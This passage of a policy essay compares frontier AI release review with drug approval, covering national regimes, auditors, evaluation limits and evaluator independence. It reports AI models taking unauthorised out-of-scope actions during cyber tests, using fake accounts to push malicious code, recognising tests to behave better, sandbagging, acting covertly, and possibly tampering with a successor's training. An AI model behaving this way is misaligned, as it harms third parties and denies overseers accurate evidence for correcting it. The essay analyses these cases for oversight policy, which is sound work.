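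In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

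A senior American official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". But British testers examined Fable 5 before its release in June, so either the policy is newer than that or it lets developers share a model once the American tests are done. If those tests run until the launch date, the British institute will effectively lose its chance to find problems before release. A reviewer that depends on goodwill can lose access even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

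### The EU: a power to recall

Under the EU's AI Act, a company doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model. If it used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines for disobeying can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

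The Commission's power to recall a model is strong, but developers can release a model unless the regulator acts, as companies could with new chemicals in the United States before 2016. The Commission must first gather enough evidence to justify a recall, and a newer model may have replaced the original by then. Recalling an open-weight model would also leave downloaded copies in circulation.

### What European rules have delayed

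European regulation had delayed some models before these powers took effect. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

This gave 68 cases, which seem to count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. They attributed another nine to causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The remaining three have no stated main cause. By that attribution, regulation was the main cause of a delay or non-release in about 7% of the 750 possible combinations of model and market.

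The main obstacle in these cases was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Most of the cases had little to do with dangerous capabilities. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

A regulator can delay a release without refusing it, as happened with Google's chatbot Bard. Google released Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU that June. Ireland's data protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information about the effects on privacy, so Google postponed the launch. Google released Bard in the EU in July, with more privacy controls.

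The four companies differed widely. Meta had the highest rates, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The most capable model of its time was delayed in the EU only once, when Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus through its website there 71 days late. European developers could still use the model through Anthropic's API from the start.

Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 there were none among publicly released models. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation. Just after the period the study covers, the export controls made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, which supports that view.

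The attribution relies on public sources, and a company that wasn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator. The figures also leave out any models that a company changed for every market to satisfy European law. They are a reasonable measure of how often Europeans had to wait, but not of how much European rules changed the models.

### China: registration that works like approval

China has the strictest system of the major AI powers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Services used only within a company are exempt.

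Officially this is a registration, but a company has to wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 and to the public only on 31 August, after receiving approval. Baidu probably spent some of those five months on ordinary product testing, and the new rules were not yet in force for most of that time.

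A technical standard published in 2024 sets out what the company must test. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as political content, discrimination and privacy. When it samples 1,000 of the model's answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

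The regulator registered 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. It lists the services it registers but publishes no figures for refusals or withdrawals, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Companies can also correct a weak application and resubmit it, as drug companies do after a complete response letter.

The Chinese system shows that a government can make AI companies wait for approval before they launch, and that hundreds of services can still reach the market. It provides less evidence about catastrophic risks, because the tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells people, and a model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computers.

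### American state laws

None of the main new state laws on frontier AI lets officials block a model before its release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, but a bad audit doesn't by itself stop a release.

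An earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

SB 53 could still hold back a model indirectly. If a developer has promised in its framework not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it can be fined for breaking that promise. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than a leading model can earn. The developer can also weaken the promise fairly easily, since it only has to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change.

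### The FRONTIER Act and private auditors

A bill in Congress would create similar national rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Democratic support. It would require model reports, risk management, independent audits and incident reporting, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors say it would protect Americans from catastrophes without a patchwork of state rules. Their summary doesn't list a government power to refuse a release.

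OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company might do so because it thinks audits will make AI safer, or because it prefers a single set of rules that it expects to meet. A coalition led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants more than the bill offers. Its letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) asks for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and urges Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor.

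Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late unless companies kept records when they made decisions and the people auditing them were truly independent. Such records could show whether a developer raised a risk threshold before or after it saw a model's test results.

Independence is difficult if developers choose and pay their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem among polluting factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors hired by the factories reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors reported much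 more accurately, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Licensing private auditors could give them a similar reason to be honest, because the government could revoke the licence of any that passed a dangerous model. Suppose a developer would pay an auditor $2 million for a false pass, and losing its licence would cost the auditor $20 million. If officials catch one false pass in 20, the auditor's expected loss is only $1 million, so it profits by cheating. Catching one in five would raise the expected loss to $4 million, more than the developer's payment. Licensing would therefore work only if the government had enough experts to recheck audits.

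An honest auditor could still come too late. If audits happened once a year, a developer could release a model and replace it six months later before an auditor had examined either one. To stop a dangerous model, the audit would have to come before release, and the law would have to make the developer wait for the result.

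## Whether AI tests are strong enough to justify a refusal

Even if the law made developers wait for an audit, the audit's evidence would have to be strong enough for a refusal to survive a challenge. When officials restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could easily dispute the report behind the decision, whereas a drug regulator could have pointed to a failed trial.

How strong a test needs to be depends on who bears the burden of proof. Drug companies bear it, so the FDA can refuse a drug over an inconclusive trial. OpenAI applied a similar rule to itself when it held back Astra because it couldn't rule out a Critical level of risk. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous would need much better evidence.

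AI evaluations are also better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that breaks into a well-protected system during a test has that ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly based on information from Anthropic. With results like these, a regulator could refuse almost any frontier model if approval required proof of safety, but very few if refusal required proof of danger.

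### Choosing the outcome in advance

A drug company normally names its trial's main outcome before it sees the results, so that it can't search the data afterwards for something that looks like success. The capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks serve a similar purpose, but developers can revise them between models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Developers are still learning which abilities matter, so there may be good reasons for such revisions, but revisions make it harder to hold a company to its original rule.

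The thresholds can also be too vague to settle a dispute. METR's evaluators had extensive non-public data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If reviewers with that much access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer could easily contest a refusal based on it.

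### Error rates

In a conventional drug trial, an ineffective drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If a regulator asks for two such trials, the chance of passing both is about 1 in 1,600. Tests of whether an AI model would escape its developer's control have no comparable figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that it is hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark means only that the developer trained the model to do well on such tests.

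Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. More runs of the same test would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use, which is the larger uncertainty.

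Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 0.03%. Even at 0.03%, it would fail about 300,000 times in a billion conversations. Drug trials also miss rare side effects, but one patient's side effect seldom harms anyone else. A single cyberattack can harm thousands.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "sandbagging".

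Models were already fairly good at recognising tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real case, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time.

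Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which researchers trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made it less likely to act covertly. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

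The same question came up after the British test of Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Developers can use the same uncertainty to dispute a bad result, by arguing that the model thought nothing in the test was real. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best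 understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's complaints and reports that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

### How long evaluators get

A Phase III drug trial typically takes one to four years, while outside evaluators of AI models usually get days or weeks. The published access times in the table come mostly from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of developers' and evaluators' reports. The last row comes from METR (2026).

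| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, on biological risks | 8 days |
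| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations of systemic risk, more than any evaluator in the table had. The table may not be representative, because developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had. Some testers have had longer. OpenAI, for example, gave outside testers access to versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch.

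Short access periods matter most when evaluators need to design new tests. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Unlike the FDA, it had no power to delay the release.

### The tested version

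The FDA approves a specific product made by a specific process, and the company needs permission for major changes. AI evaluators often test something different from what customers get. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the British institute tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

If a reviewer refuses release based on tests of a model without its safeguards, the developer can dispute the refusal because the released product would have those safeguards. The reviewer would need to test the model with and without them, and repeat some of the tests whenever the developer changed the model or its safeguards.

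### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developer didn't intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

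The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers couldn't check the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

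A drug regulator that received such a review might refuse the application because the applicant hadn't made its case, but a regulator that had to prove danger would have to clear the models, since even the critics thought the risk was low. The argument for safety also weakens as models improve. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer needs a new argument for its successor, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods could provide one.

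### Who controls the evidence

Drug companies pay for their own trials, so payment alone can't explain why AI evaluations are less independent. The FDA receives detailed trial data, can inspect the clinics and writes its own conclusions, which the company can't edit. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR did the work without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

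Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The October review suggests that these ties don't prevent METR from criticising Anthropic, but METR has no power to act on its criticism.

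Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported this on 2 October. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

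The researchers dispute this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter said he had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

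OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from evaluators it has invited in. But the researchers feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators will hear less from employees, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

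### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, ideally with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic began giving a team from METR such access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is working with the consultancy Accenture to expand capacity for this work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success.

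In September, Altman promised "employee level" access to OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the resulting programme looks much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names four evaluators. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies how models work internally.

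Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would warn readers that evidence is missing but wouldn't give a regulator that evidence.

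Better access has already produced a similar problem at Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The FDA also keeps trade secrets from the public, but it can use them to justify a refusal, and a court can examine them.

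### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

Carpenter and Ezell also saw a problem more basic than the obstacles to deterrence. If a regulator copied FDA's system for frontier AI, it would be hard to say what it was approving. A drug is a particular substance for a particular use, but one AI model can become thousands of products as other companies retrain it or connect it to new tools. Responsibility is also spread among many developers and users.

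They also argued that nobody can list all the serious harms of frontier AI in advance, let alone give each a probability, whereas a drug trial estimates the frequency of outcomes that doctors know how to recognise. Some harms could also spread from one system or user to others, so testing a small sample might reveal little about the danger of wide release.

One reply is that regulators can start with imperfect tests. In 1938, a decade before the first modern randomised trial, Congress gave the FDA the power to review new drugs for safety. Methods then improved, partly because companies had to satisfy the agency. Tests of cyberattack skills have become much more convincing since Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024. When Astra found and used previously unknown flaws during a test, OpenAI could justify a hold without a theory of every possible harm.

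Cotra thinks AI will probably need industry-wide safety standards, but that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would first have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence, so that other scientists can check their reasoning. That would make a later refusal easier to defend, but her proposal doesn't cover what a regulator should do about a dangerous model in the meantime.

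Another reply is to review companies as well as individual models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that periodic assessments of this kind looked much more promising for misalignment risks than examining one model at its release. Reviewing companies would also partly avoid the problem of defining the product. But a regulator would need the power to restrict how a company develops and uses its models, because refusing a release would not stop the company from using them internally.

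### Before release and after it

Companies use their newest models for research and programming long before the public can, so a review just before release comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also tamper with its successor's training. Its success would depend partly on the company's monitoring and security, which a test of the model alone wouldn't measure.

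Until 1962, American drug law had a similar gap, which let thalidomide reach patients during the FDA's review. For AI, any check on use before release is still mostly up to the developer. Anthropic does its own review before using a model internally. But Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei has defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

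After release, a developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It can't shut down an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the weights (the numbers that store what the model learned) can run their own copy, remove its safeguards through further training, and pass it on.

A drug company can recall unsold stock, and the tablets people already have will run out or expire, but copies of an open-weight model can last indefinitely. Reviewers therefore have to consider what people might train the model to do years later, with better methods than the testers had.
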